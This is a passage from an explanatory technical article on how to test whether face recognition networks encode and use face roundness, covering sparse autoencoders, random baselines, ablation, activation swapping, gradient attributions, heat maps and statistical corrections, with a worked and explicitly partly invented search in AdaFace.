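The sparsity penalty can reward absorption. Suppose roundness has the direction (1, 0) and babyhood (0, 1), and every baby has a round face, so a baby's face is (1, 1). Separate latents for roundness and babyhood would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single "round baby" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) could rebuild the face with an activation of 1.41, so its penalty would be lower. The roundness latent would then be active on round-faced adults but not on babies, and so would miss some of the roundest faces.

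Peng, Kleinberg and Garg saw something similar with words. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for the letter "a" was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab" and 99% of those beginning with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the nearest equivalent was active on only 24% and 39%, and separate latents were active instead on most of those examples. But the broad latent returned in still larger dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when the smaller autoencoders were allowed as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents had caused it. A search for roundness should therefore vary both the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents.

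### Comparison with random dictionaries

We may learn little about the network from a latent, even if the images that activate it most strongly look alike. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by preventing autoencoders from learning properly. In one version, the dictionary vectors were random and never changed. In another, they had to stay close to their random starting directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

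On a language model, these restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on three common tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a written description predicted a latent's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a known concept with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

Training made some difference. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing, and they reconstructed the activations more accurately in all 30. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders. They also examined rarely active latents in CLIP's image network. In two of the four layers, some trained latents showed clearer concepts than random ones, but in the other two many were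 ambiguous.

Their experiment on artificial data is more worrying because they knew the true features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 neurons, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The top-k type recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild its input fairly well and still miss most of the features.

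Face templates may be especially likely to produce convincing latents by chance. Photographs of similar-looking people have similar templates, so the faces furthest along a random direction may well share an age, sex or build. Rot and colleagues compared their latents with the original neurons and with the directions of greatest variation, but not with a random dictionary. For that comparison, examiners would look at images for trained and random latents without knowing which were which. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a statistical method for limiting false discoveries among latents.

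In a space with 512 axes, the best match among 65,536 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.19 with the direction for roundness. If an experimenter found the roundness direction from rendered faces, and a latent's dictionary vector had a similarity of 0.6 with it, the match would be unlikely to be due to chance.

### When roundness follows a curve

An autoencoder gives each latent one straight direction, but a graded feature can follow a curve through activation space. Plesh and colleagues saw this for head angle, where the average templates formed a horseshoe. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how autoencoders represent such curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds.

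If templates move along a quarter of a circle as faces get rounder, an autoencoder could represent the curve with two latents that both vary smoothly, or with a separate latent for each part of the curve.

| Face | Position | Two shared latents | Three separate latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Medium | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Round | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

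Both versions rebuild all three faces perfectly, but the activations for the medium face add up to 1.41 in the first and 1 in the second, so the sparsity penalty favours separate latents. Bhalla and colleagues call the first capture and the second shattering. They also describe dilution, a messier mixture in which many overlapping latents cover the curve.

Researchers found dilution in a language model when they trained five types of autoencoder on its activations and looked at graded or cyclical concepts such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. Rebuilding a concept's curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupied. No single latent represented the year, for example. Some latents were active once every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

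If the same thing happens to roundness, ranking latents by their correlation with a roundness score could be misleading. Suppose ten latents are each on for a different tenth of the roundness range and off otherwise. The latent for the roundest faces would have a correlation of 0.52 with roundness (scored from 1 to 10), and those in the middle only about 0.06, even though the ten together would place every face in the correct tenth. Plotting each latent's activation against roundness would show the pattern, as it did for the monkey cells that responded to face proportions.

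This could also explain some of the differences between dictionaries. A curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways, so two autoencoders might put the boundaries in different places. A roundness latent that appears in only one dictionary might be one piece of a curve that both dictionaries represent. The experimenter should therefore compare groups of latents as well as single ones.

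Bhalla and colleagues propose finding such groups without labels, by looking for latents that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. In the language model, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty. They warn that it is unreliable when latents respond to several things at once, and they did not test a face recogniser.

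With roundness scores available, fitting a probe to all the latents at once would be simpler, but it may work no better than fitting one to the original activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an earlier comparison on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, in which classifiers using latents did no better than classifiers using the language model's own activations. One likely reason is that the autoencoder loses information when it rebuilds its input. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to look for. In a face recogniser, such a concept could be a combination of cheek width and chin length that has no everyday name and that the network encodes instead of roundness.

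## How can one show that the network uses the feature?

The most direct way is to change roundness and check whether the network's decisions change. Editing the photograph shows whether roundness affects decisions, but not which neurons are responsible. Altering activations inside the network can identify the neurons, but it may put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. Gradients estimate the effect of a very small change and are quicker to compute than running either experiment, but the estimates need checking against one of those experiments.

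### Changing the photograph

In the simplest experiment, the experimenter renders a face twice, changing only its roundness, and runs both versions through the network. Neurons whose activations change are responding to something in the edit, and the angle between the two templates shows how much of that response reaches the output. The experimenter then compares each version with another photograph of the same person to check whether the edit stops the face from matching at the threshold in use. Both versions are also compared with photographs of other people, because the rounder face might match a round-faced stranger.

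Edits made with an image generator need a further control, because redrawing a face can itself change who it looks like. Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition*, tested edits to 26 attributes, including double chins, and also had the generator redraw each face with no attribute changed. Suppose that 2% of the original photographs fail to match, compared with 10% of the redrawn ones and 12% of those with an added double chin. Redrawing then accounts for 8 of the 10 extra percentage points, and the chin for only 2.

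Xu and colleagues trained a 10-layer network to name their 2,000 invented people, then randomly altered the shape or the surface colour of two of them. The network named every face correctly when only the shape had changed. When only the surface colour had changed, its accuracy fell by about 55%, although to human eyes the shape changes made the faces look more like different people. The researchers then made the shape changes five times as large, which produced grotesque faces. The network still gave the original name to 97% of one person's distorted faces and 94% of the other's.

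A network can therefore name faces almost perfectly while hardly depending on their shape, so we shouldn't assume that a network relies on roundness just because people notice it. The network's score for the right person did vary with the jaw line, mouth and forehead in one case and with the cheeks in the other, but rarely by enough to give another name the highest score. The layer just before the output also carried information about many facial features that did not affect the final score.

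A real recogniser might behave differently for several reasons. This network had to pick one of 2,000 names, so a distorted face with familiar colouring had no better match on the list. Its training images showed each person with seven expressions and at three ages, which taught it to tolerate some changes in shape. The alterations to shape and colour may not have been equally large by any measure relevant to the network. Xu, Garrod and colleagues blurred the faces instead in a companion paper, *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*. Accuracy was 97% when they removed the finest of five levels of detail and 16% when they removed the finest two. The outline of a face survives that much blurring, so the outline alone wasn't enough for this network.

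Later experiments on networks trained with real photographs have given conflicting results about whether they use shape. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, varied shape and surface appearance separately in rendered faces and tested which of two alternatives was judged more like a target. The network's answers favoured shape in 60.4% of front-view trials, compared with 70.1% for people. These percentages depend on how large the differences in shape and appearance were, but a network that ignored shape would be unlikely to produce them. However, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, found that networks fine-tuned on face photographs almost completely failed at a task based on geometry alone. These results could both be right if a network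 uses shape when the usual colours and textures are present but fails on smooth grey faces because its training included nothing like them.

Roundness is only one aspect of face shape, and the most closely related evidence suggests that it plays a modest role. In *ReliableSwap*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) changed one part of the face at a time and measured how similar the changed face's template was to the original face's template.

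| Part changed | Similarity to original | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.76 | 41° |
| Nose | 0.90 | 26° |
| Mouth | 0.91 | 24° |
| Jaw | 0.95 | 18° |

Changing the jaw moved the template less than switching to another photograph of the same person usually does, since two photographs of the same person have an average similarity of about 0.71. Yuan and colleagues, who were studying face-swapping software, noticed that its output could have an obviously wrong lower face and still get a high identity score. However, the table doesn't show how large each change was, and a new pair of eyes may be a bigger change than a new jaw.

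Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, removed the outline altogether. They trained a network on only the central quarter of each crop, roughly the eyes and nose. This network matched pairs of LFW photographs with 99.72% accuracy, compared with 99.82% for a network trained on whole crops. Over seven collections, the averages were 94.4% and 95.1%. A recogniser can therefore do very well without seeing the outline, but a network that does see it may still use it.

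Two other experiments changed the proportions of faces and reached opposite conclusions. *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features* (Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel, 2024) compared two sets of edits to 25 faces. One set altered features that people rely on to recognise faces, including hair, lip thickness and eye colour. The other altered features people rely on less, including face proportions and the distance between the eyes. In a network trained on faces, the first set moved the templates further, although both sets changed the pixels by about the same amount. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole, 2024) found that moving the eyes or mouth changed the templates of two networks more than replacing them with somebody else's did. Moving them also changed the pixels slightly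 more, but the difference between moving and replacing was much larger in the templates.

Neither experiment isolates roundness. Abudarham and colleagues changed several features at once, so the face's proportions may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. Strehle and colleagues changed the spacing inside the face but not its outline. Spacing is also awkward to test in a recogniser that aligns faces by the eyes, because alignment would shrink a face whose eyes had moved apart. A roundness edit that leaves the eyes, nose and mouth in place avoids this problem.

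*A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) reports that ArcFace recognised people labelled as having round faces much less accurately. This is a correlation across photographs and doesn't show that ArcFace uses roundness. The "round" labels, which came from MAAD-Face, are also unreliable. Recognition was more accurate than average for photographs labelled Chubby or Double Chin, which is odd if fuller faces reduce accuracy.

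### Switching neurons off

Once an edit has shown that roundness affects decisions, ablation can help find the neurons responsible. It replaces a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over many faces, and leaves the rest of the network to run normally. The average is usually the better choice. Suppose a neuron's activation is 50 for long faces and 54 for round ones. Setting it to 52 removes the information about roundness while changing the activation by only 2. Zero is at least 50 away from the neuron's normal values, and later layers may never have received it during training, so any damage could come from the unfamiliar value rather than the loss of information about roundness.

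Switching off 20 neurons will usually do some harm whatever they encode, so the experimenter should compare the result with switching off many random groups of 20 from the same layer, preferably ones whose activations vary about as much. If switching off the roundness group does more harm than switching off 990 of 1,000 random groups, chance is an unlikely explanation. The harm should also be concentrated in pairs of people whose faces differ mainly in roundness.

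It may seem obvious that the neurons most selective for a feature will matter most, but early experiments on object classifiers suggested otherwise. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), scored each channel for its preference for one class of image:

selectivity = (mean for that class − mean for other classes) / (mean for that class + mean for other classes)

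A channel with an average activation of 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In networks trained on small photographs, switching off the more selective channels tended to reduce accuracy less, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Nearly all of this effect came from the early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, notes that most single neurons had little effect on accuracy, and that networks that generalised well withstood the loss of neurons better than networks that had memorised their training images. Switching off one neuron in a good recogniser may therefore do very little, whatever that neuron encodes.

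*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* largely resolved the puzzle by looking at individual classes. Removing a channel that responded to beds lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing more selective channels did less harm to overall accuracy and more harm to the class they affected most. Removing the five most important channels for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random channels had almost no effect. That last comparison is a little unfair, because the five were chosen for the damage their removal did. It would be fairer to choose them on one set of images and measure the damage on another.

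The same thing could easily happen with roundness. If only 1% of pairs depend on it, a 20-point drop in accuracy on those pairs lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which is easy to miss.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether a network needs to develop selective neurons at all in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). They added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded selectivity. One network lost no accuracy when its selectivity was 2.5 times lower, and only about 2 points when it had almost none. Rewarding selectivity made networks less accurate. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains that ablation can't show whether a network needs to develop selective neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with that neuron present. Conversely, a recogniser that could have learned to work without selective neurons may still depend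 on the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning during the early epochs, the first passes through the training images, so a roundness neuron that seems useless in the finished network could have helped to train it.

Ablation can also miss neurons because others do the same job. Suppose two neurons both measure roundness and the next layer uses whichever activation is larger. Switching off either one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters, even though switching off both removes roundness completely. Testing groups of neurons helps, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all, so the experimenter has to start with neurons that respond similarly to the rendered faces.

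### Swapping activations

Swapping avoids some of these problems by using activations from a real run of the network. The experimenter runs the long and the round version of a rendered face, copies the activations of a few neurons from the round run into the long run, and lets the later layers finish. Any change in the similarity to a third photograph must have passed through those neurons. A useful measure is

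share of effect = (similarity after swap − similarity for long version) / (similarity for round version − similarity for long version)

Suppose the long version of a face scores 0.60 and the round version 0.70. If the long version scores 0.67 with ten neurons' activations copied from the round version, those ten account for 70% of the effect. Random groups of ten might account for 2%. Both versions should show the same person, because activations from someone else would also reflect differences in eyes, skin and age. Even then, the mix of old and new activations may be one that no real face produces.

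When roundness is spread over many neurons, it makes more sense to remove a direction. For a direction d of length 1, the usual formula is

new activations = a − ((a − average) · d) d

This sets the component along d to its average and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. If d is the decoding direction, though, removing it can also change other features. In the earlier example, neuron 1 responded to roundness plus lighting and neuron 2 to lighting only, so a round face in bright light (roundness 1, lighting 2) had the activations (3, 2). The decoding direction was (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length 1, and all the averages were zero. Removing this direction gives (2.5, 2.5). The decoded roundness is now zero, but the lighting has changed from 2 to 2.5, so either could have caused a change in the network's decision.

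A better formula reads roundness with the decoding direction w and removes it along the encoding direction e:

new activations = a − ((a − average) · w) e / (w · e)

With w = (1, −1) and e = (1, 0), the result is (2, 2). These are the activations for a face of average roundness in the original light.

In the template, we can calculate the effect of a direction without any experiment. If both templates have length 1, then

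similarity = (x · d)(y · d) + contribution of everything at right angles to d

If both templates have a component of 0.1 along the roundness direction, roundness contributes 0.01 to their similarity. Removing that contribution would change the decision only for pairs already very close to the threshold. A typical component along a random direction in 512 dimensions is about 0.04, which contributes about 0.002. In hidden layers, a small component can matter more because later layers may amplify it.

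### A direction that creates its own effect

One can also swap only the component along the direction d, taking it from the other face. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can make a network seem to use information it does not use. For example, neuron 1 might be 1 for round faces and −1 for long ones, but the next layer gives it a weight of zero. Neuron 2 might be 0 for every face, but the next layer would respond if it became active.

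| Activations | Neuron 1 (ignored) | Neuron 2 (used) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long face | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round face | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long face after swapping along (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two faces' activations differ by (2, 0), which has a component of 1.41 along the chosen direction. Adding 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) to the long face's activations switches on neuron 2, which is normally silent, and changes the output. The output is 0 for both real faces, so the swap has used a difference in neuron 1 that doesn't normally affect the output. The direction still looks like the network's roundness direction, because the swap changes the output only when the faces differ in roundness.

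Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in language models, including for a task where the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something. They suggest splitting the direction into the part that cannot change the next layer and the part that can, then repeating the swap with only the second part. In the example, that part is neuron 2, which is 0 for both faces, so the effect disappears.

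Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also cover some sensible explanations. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Even if they are right, the toy example shows that a change in output doesn't by itself prove that the network uses the feature. The risk of error is greatest when a search picks the direction with the largest effect, since the search can find silent neurons. The average difference in activations between rendered round and long faces is a safer direction. In the table this difference is (2, 0), and swapping along it turns the long face's activations into the round face's, with no change in output.

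### Estimating effects with gradients

A gradient shows how much an output would change if each activation changed very slightly, but a face recogniser has no obvious output to use. An object classifier has a "zebra" score, whereas a recogniser outputs only a template of 512 numbers, none of which is a decision. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, calculated how much each part of the face affected each template number and added up the sizes of the effects. The total measures how strongly a part affects the template, but not whether it makes two people look more alike. To explain a match, they used the similarity of one pair of photographs as the output.

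Kim and colleagues, who introduced the concept activation vector in 2018, also devised a score to go with it, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). For each image, it multiplies the gradient by the concept's direction v:

sensitivity = gradient of the output · v

TCAV score = images with a positive sensitivity / all images tested

If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Kim and colleagues compared such scores with those for directions fitted to random sets of images, because a random direction can also get a high score.

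For face recognition, the sign of the sensitivity depends on the other photograph. Take two of the templates from the first section, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), and suppose the second number measures roundness. Making the first face slightly rounder moves it further from the second (a sensitivity of −0.09), while making the second face slightly rounder moves it closer to the first (+0.12). Over many random pairs, about half the sensitivities would be positive, so the TCAV score would be near 0.5 even in a network that relied heavily on roundness. The experimenter should therefore test only pairs in which the other face is rounder, where a network that uses roundness should score well above 0.5.

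The score has two other weaknesses. It counts a sensitivity of 0.001 the same as one of 0.5, so it doesn't measure how much roundness matters. It also uses the weights of a fitted classifier, which are a decoding direction, but measuring what happens when a face gets rounder requires the encoding direction. Suppose the output in the earlier example depends only on neuron 2, the lighting neuron, so that the gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity along the encoding direction (1, 0) is correctly 0, but along the decoding direction (1, −1) it is −1 for every image, which wrongly suggests that roundness always lowers the output.

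Neuron conductance, from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), divides a change in output among the neurons of a layer. It follows the network as the input moves step by step from a baseline to the actual image:

conductance of neuron j = ∫ (∂output / ∂aⱼ) daⱼ

At each step, we multiply the change in the neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to that neuron, then add up the results. Suppose roundness r rises from 0 to 2 and three neurons respond to it.

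| Neuron | Activation | Weight in the output | Change in activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | r − 1, or 0 if negative | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5r | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The conductances add up to 4, which equals the change in the output. Neuron 3 responds most strongly to roundness but contributes nothing. Neuron 2 contributes as much as neuron 1, but a gradient taken at r = 0.5 would have missed its contribution because neuron 2 is still inactive at that point.

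For roundness, the baseline should be the long version of the same rendered face. With a black image, which is a common baseline, the conductances would account for the difference between a face and no face. The steps should be faces of gradually increasing roundness, because blending the pixels of the long and round versions would produce faces with two faint outlines. The output would be the similarity to a fixed second photograph. A neuron with a high conductance is a good candidate for swapping, which tests whether the estimate was right.

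### Why a heat map over the jaw isn't enough

Heat maps are the most common way to explain a face match. They colour the parts of a photograph that affect the score, and it's tempting to read a bright jaw as evidence that the network uses face shape. Doh and colleagues hide the same part of the face in both photographs and calculate

change = original similarity − similarity with the part hidden in both

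If hiding the jaws lowers the similarity from 0.70 to 0.55, the change is 0.15, so the jaws had made the two faces look more alike. A negative change means the jaws had made the faces look less alike. Larger regions tend to have larger effects, so Doh and colleagues also adjust for area.

Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues, in *XAIface*, describe two other methods for ArcFace that use random masks. One applies 10,000 masks, each enlarged from a grid of 5 by 5 cells, and groups them by whether the similarity rose or fell. The other applies 1,000 masks made of patches 30 pixels wide and correlates each pixel's visibility with the similarity. On a 112-pixel crop, a grid cell is about 22 pixels wide, so it can cover the edge of the jaw, the skin beside it and some of the background.

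Some of these images are poor even as maps of important pixels. Ozturk and colleagues tested them by revealing the supposedly important pixels first, which should raise the similarity quickly. They also tested hiding those pixels first, which should lower it quickly. They averaged the similarity over each process.

| Heat map | Revealing first (higher is better) | Hiding first (lower is better) |
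|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| xSSAB, from gradients | 0.660 | 0.481 |
| xFace, from masks | 0.787 | 0.282 |
| Ozturk and colleagues' network | 0.822 | 0.199 |

The gradient method did no better than chance on the first test. xFace did much better but must run the network 2,260 times to make one map. The network in the last row computes a separate template for each of 33 small patches and averages them, so the similarity of two photographs is an exact sum of contributions from pairs of patches.

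Even an exact heat map doesn't show which property of the jaw mattered, because hiding the jaw removes its curve, its width, the skin and any stubble together. Roundness also depends on the face's width relative to its height, which no small patch contains. Three networks could each use a different property to compare two photographs of the same person, and hiding the jaw would lower the similarity in all three. Their heat maps would look alike, but editing one of the photographs would distinguish the networks.

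| What the network uses | Hide the jaw | Widen the face only | Widen and lengthen the face equally | Replace the skin texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of width to height | Falls | Changes | No change | No change |
| Width | Falls | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Skin texture | Falls | Little change | Little change | Changes |

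## How would a complete search for roundness run in one network?

The search below uses AdaFace, which anyone can download and examine with the FaceMINT library from Rot and colleagues. The results are invented, except those attributed to a named source.

The search tests whether a small group of neurons in one middle layer encodes roundness, and whether AdaFace uses them to tell people apart. Suppose the layer has 256 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, or 50,176 neurons. The search also covers the 512 neurons of the template.

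### The score and the split

The researcher collects ten photographs each of 3,000 people who were not in AdaFace's training set. Raters compare frontal photographs in pairs for roundness, which gives each person one graded score. The researcher fixes this score before looking at any neuron, because trying several scores and keeping the one that works best would make a chance result more likely.

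A second panel then repeats the exercise. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.81, even a neuron that measured roundness perfectly would correlate at only √0.81, or 0.90, with either set. If the panels barely agree, the search should stop here, since there would be no stable property to look for.

Next, the researcher divides the people into three groups of 1,000, for ranking neurons, choosing a group of neurons and running the final test. All ten photographs of a person stay together, and the researcher averages each neuron's activation over them. Treating the 10,000 photographs in one group as independent would be a serious mistake. It would understate the variance of a chance correlation by a factor of

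1 + (photographs per person − 1) × share of the neuron's variance due to identity

Parde and colleagues found that identity explained about 69% of the variance in a typical template neuron, which gives a variance inflation factor of 1 + 9 × 0.69, or 7.2. A test meant to pass 5% of neurons unrelated to roundness would then pass about 47% of them, or roughly 240 of the 512.

### Ranking the neurons

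With 1,000 independent people, a correlation above about 0.06 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If none of the template's neurons encodes roundness, the expected number of false hits is still

512 × 0.05 = 25.6

For the middle layer, the expected number of false hits is about 2,509. These figures are averages, and because neurons are correlated, one sample of people might produce 5 false hits in the template and another 80.

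The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false hit in a layer below 5%. For the 512 template neurons, the threshold becomes 0.05/512, or about 0.0001, which requires a correlation of about 0.12. In the middle layer, the required correlation is about 0.15.

The number of tests has to include every test the researcher tried. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of networks that process tables of data, counts every pair of neuron and concept, then doubles the total because it tests each pair in two ways. Someone who tried four roundness scores on the template would run 2,048 tests and, without a correction, should expect about 102 false hits.

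The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when many neurons respond alike, a problem that shuffling avoids. The researcher randomly reassigns the roundness scores among the people, records the largest correlation in the layer, and repeats this 1,000 times. A neuron passes if its correlation with the original scores exceeds the 95th percentile of those 1,000 values. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding interpretable neurons, also uses a correction based on the largest value.

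Suppose 2,900 neurons in the middle layer pass, and the best has a correlation of 0.62. In the template, 130 pass and the best reaches 0.31. If no neuron passed, or if the best ones failed on the second group of people, that would count against the claim.

Passing still doesn't show that training produced the response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar problem in BERT, a language model. Linear probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The paper recommends calculating

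p = (1 + random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + all random copies)

With 99 untrained copies of AdaFace, the lowest possible p is 0.01. If the best neuron in many of those copies also reaches 0.62, training probably did not produce the response.

For the template, random rotation is a more useful comparison. The researcher rotates the templates 99 times and finds the best of the 512 new axes each time. If those best axes have correlations between 0.27 and 0.34, the best real neuron, at 0.31, is no better than an arbitrary axis and shouldn't be called a roundness neuron.

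### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder latents

A researcher who searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary faces the same problem with more candidates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a method called knockoffs, which aims to limit the share of false hits among the latents it selects. It generates an artificial copy of each latent, with the same pattern of correlations as the original but no information about roundness beyond what the real latents already contain. A probe that favours few non-zero weights then uses the originals and copies together, and each latent gets a score:

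W = size of the latent's weight − size of its copy's weight

A latent that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a 10% limit, the method uses the smallest threshold t that satisfies

(1 + latents with W ≤ −t) / (latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The paper tested the 512 most active of a language model's 32,768 latents for a connection with positive or negative film reviews, and 129 passed. With 129 selected, at most 11 latents can have scores of −t or below, since (11 + 1)/129 is just under 0.1.

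The 10% limit is only approximate here, because the paper's copies were generated as if activations followed a bell curve, and many latents are zero most of the time. Testing only the most active latents could also miss one that responds to a few very round faces. Knockoffs don't remove confounds either, so a latent for body weight could easily predict roundness better than its copy.

### Correcting for body weight

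Suppose roundness and body weight have a correlation of 0.6, and a neuron responds only to weight, with a correlation of 0.8. The neuron's correlation with roundness is then

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

This is far above the threshold of 0.15, so no correction for multiple testing would remove it. The partial correlation measures what remains between the neuron and roundness after accounting for weight:

partial correlation = (r_NR − r_NW × r_RW) / √((1 − r_NW²)(1 − r_RW²))

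Here N is the neuron, R is roundness and W is weight. For this neuron the numerator is 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6, which is zero. The table adds three other invented neurons from the middle layer.

| Neuron | Correlation with roundness | Correlation with weight | Partial correlation with roundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

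Neuron 4 moves from last place to second. To handle several confounds at once with the same method, the researcher predicts both the activation and the roundness score from weight, age, sex and ancestry, then correlates the parts that those variables don't predict. If the correlations for the leading neurons all fell to about zero, the claim would fail.

A partial correlation above zero is less conclusive, because it depends on how well the researcher measured the confound. Suppose software estimates weight from the photographs, and its estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with true weight. The estimates then have a correlation of 0.48 with roundness and 0.64 with neuron 3. The partial correlation for neuron 3 is 0.26 instead of zero, so the neuron would pass even though it responds only to weight. Only tests on faces that differ in roundness and nothing else can show whether a neuron responds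 to roundness itself.

### From a ranking to a group

The twelve neurons with the highest partial correlations might all measure the same thing, so they wouldn't necessarily make the best set. A better method starts with the best neuron and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the prediction of the target, which is the part of the roundness score that the confounds can't predict. The researcher decides in advance to stop when the set's correlation with this target, measured on the second group of people, is within 0.02 of the whole layer's.

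| Neurons used | Chosen one by one | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| All 50,176 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In these invented results, twelve neurons are enough. They may not be the smallest group that works, because this layer has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible groups of twelve, too many to test. The whole-layer figure may also be too low, since a probe with 50,176 weights is hard to fit on 1,000 people.

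The column for random neurons matters because random groups can do surprisingly well. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) studied the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of an object classifier. A probe on a random 20% of them came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at sorting small pictures into ten classes. Recognising 102 kinds of flower took far more neurons. If random groups of twelve had predicted roundness as well as the chosen twelve, there would be no reason to single those twelve out. If predicting roundness took thousands of neurons, that would also count against the claim.

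### Edited faces and ablation

The researcher next tests the group of neurons on rendered faces, using a long and a round version of each of 300 faces. The two versions match in age, sex, skin, expression and signs of body weight. Suppose the group's prediction rises by 0.9 points for every point of added roundness. The prediction should barely change when the researcher widens the nose, thickens the neck or moves the whole face by a few pixels. The group would fail this test if moving the face changed the prediction as much as making the face rounder.

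For the ablation, the researcher sets the twelve neurons to their average activations and compares pairs of photographs of different people who look alike except in roundness. Rot and colleagues give AdaFace's match threshold as a similarity of 0.25. Suppose the share of these pairs that wrongly match rises from 3.0% to 5.5%, while errors on ordinary pairs hardly change. The researcher then ablates 999 random groups of twelve neurons from the same layer, and four of them raise the share of wrong matches at least as much. By the earlier formula, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

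Comparing the result with random groups of neurons can change the conclusion considerably. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier claim that a few neurons in language models detect and influence false answers. Switching off nine such neurons lowered one model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have been unrelated to which neurons were chosen.

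Template neurons are harder to ablate cleanly. *Multi IVE Privacy Enhancement of Multiple Soft Biometrics in Face Embeddings* (2023) removes template entries one after another to hide sex, age and ethnicity. It notes that such attributes are highly entangled in templates and that hiding them harms recognition. A drop in accuracy after removing template neurons could therefore come from losing other information about the face.

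### A second training run

The researcher trains AdaFace again on the same photographs, starting from new random weights. Neuron 7,214 in the first copy doesn't correspond to neuron 7,214 in the second, so the researcher can't match neurons by number. The researcher repeats the whole search, then looks for neurons in the second copy whose activations follow those of the original twelve across the same faces. Suppose the new search finds a group of 14, and nine of the original twelve have a close match. If the second copy needed 4,000 neurons to encode roundness, the small group would be an accident of one training run. Diniz and Schwartz averaged the accuracy of their probes over six copies of one recogniser, which can hide such differences.

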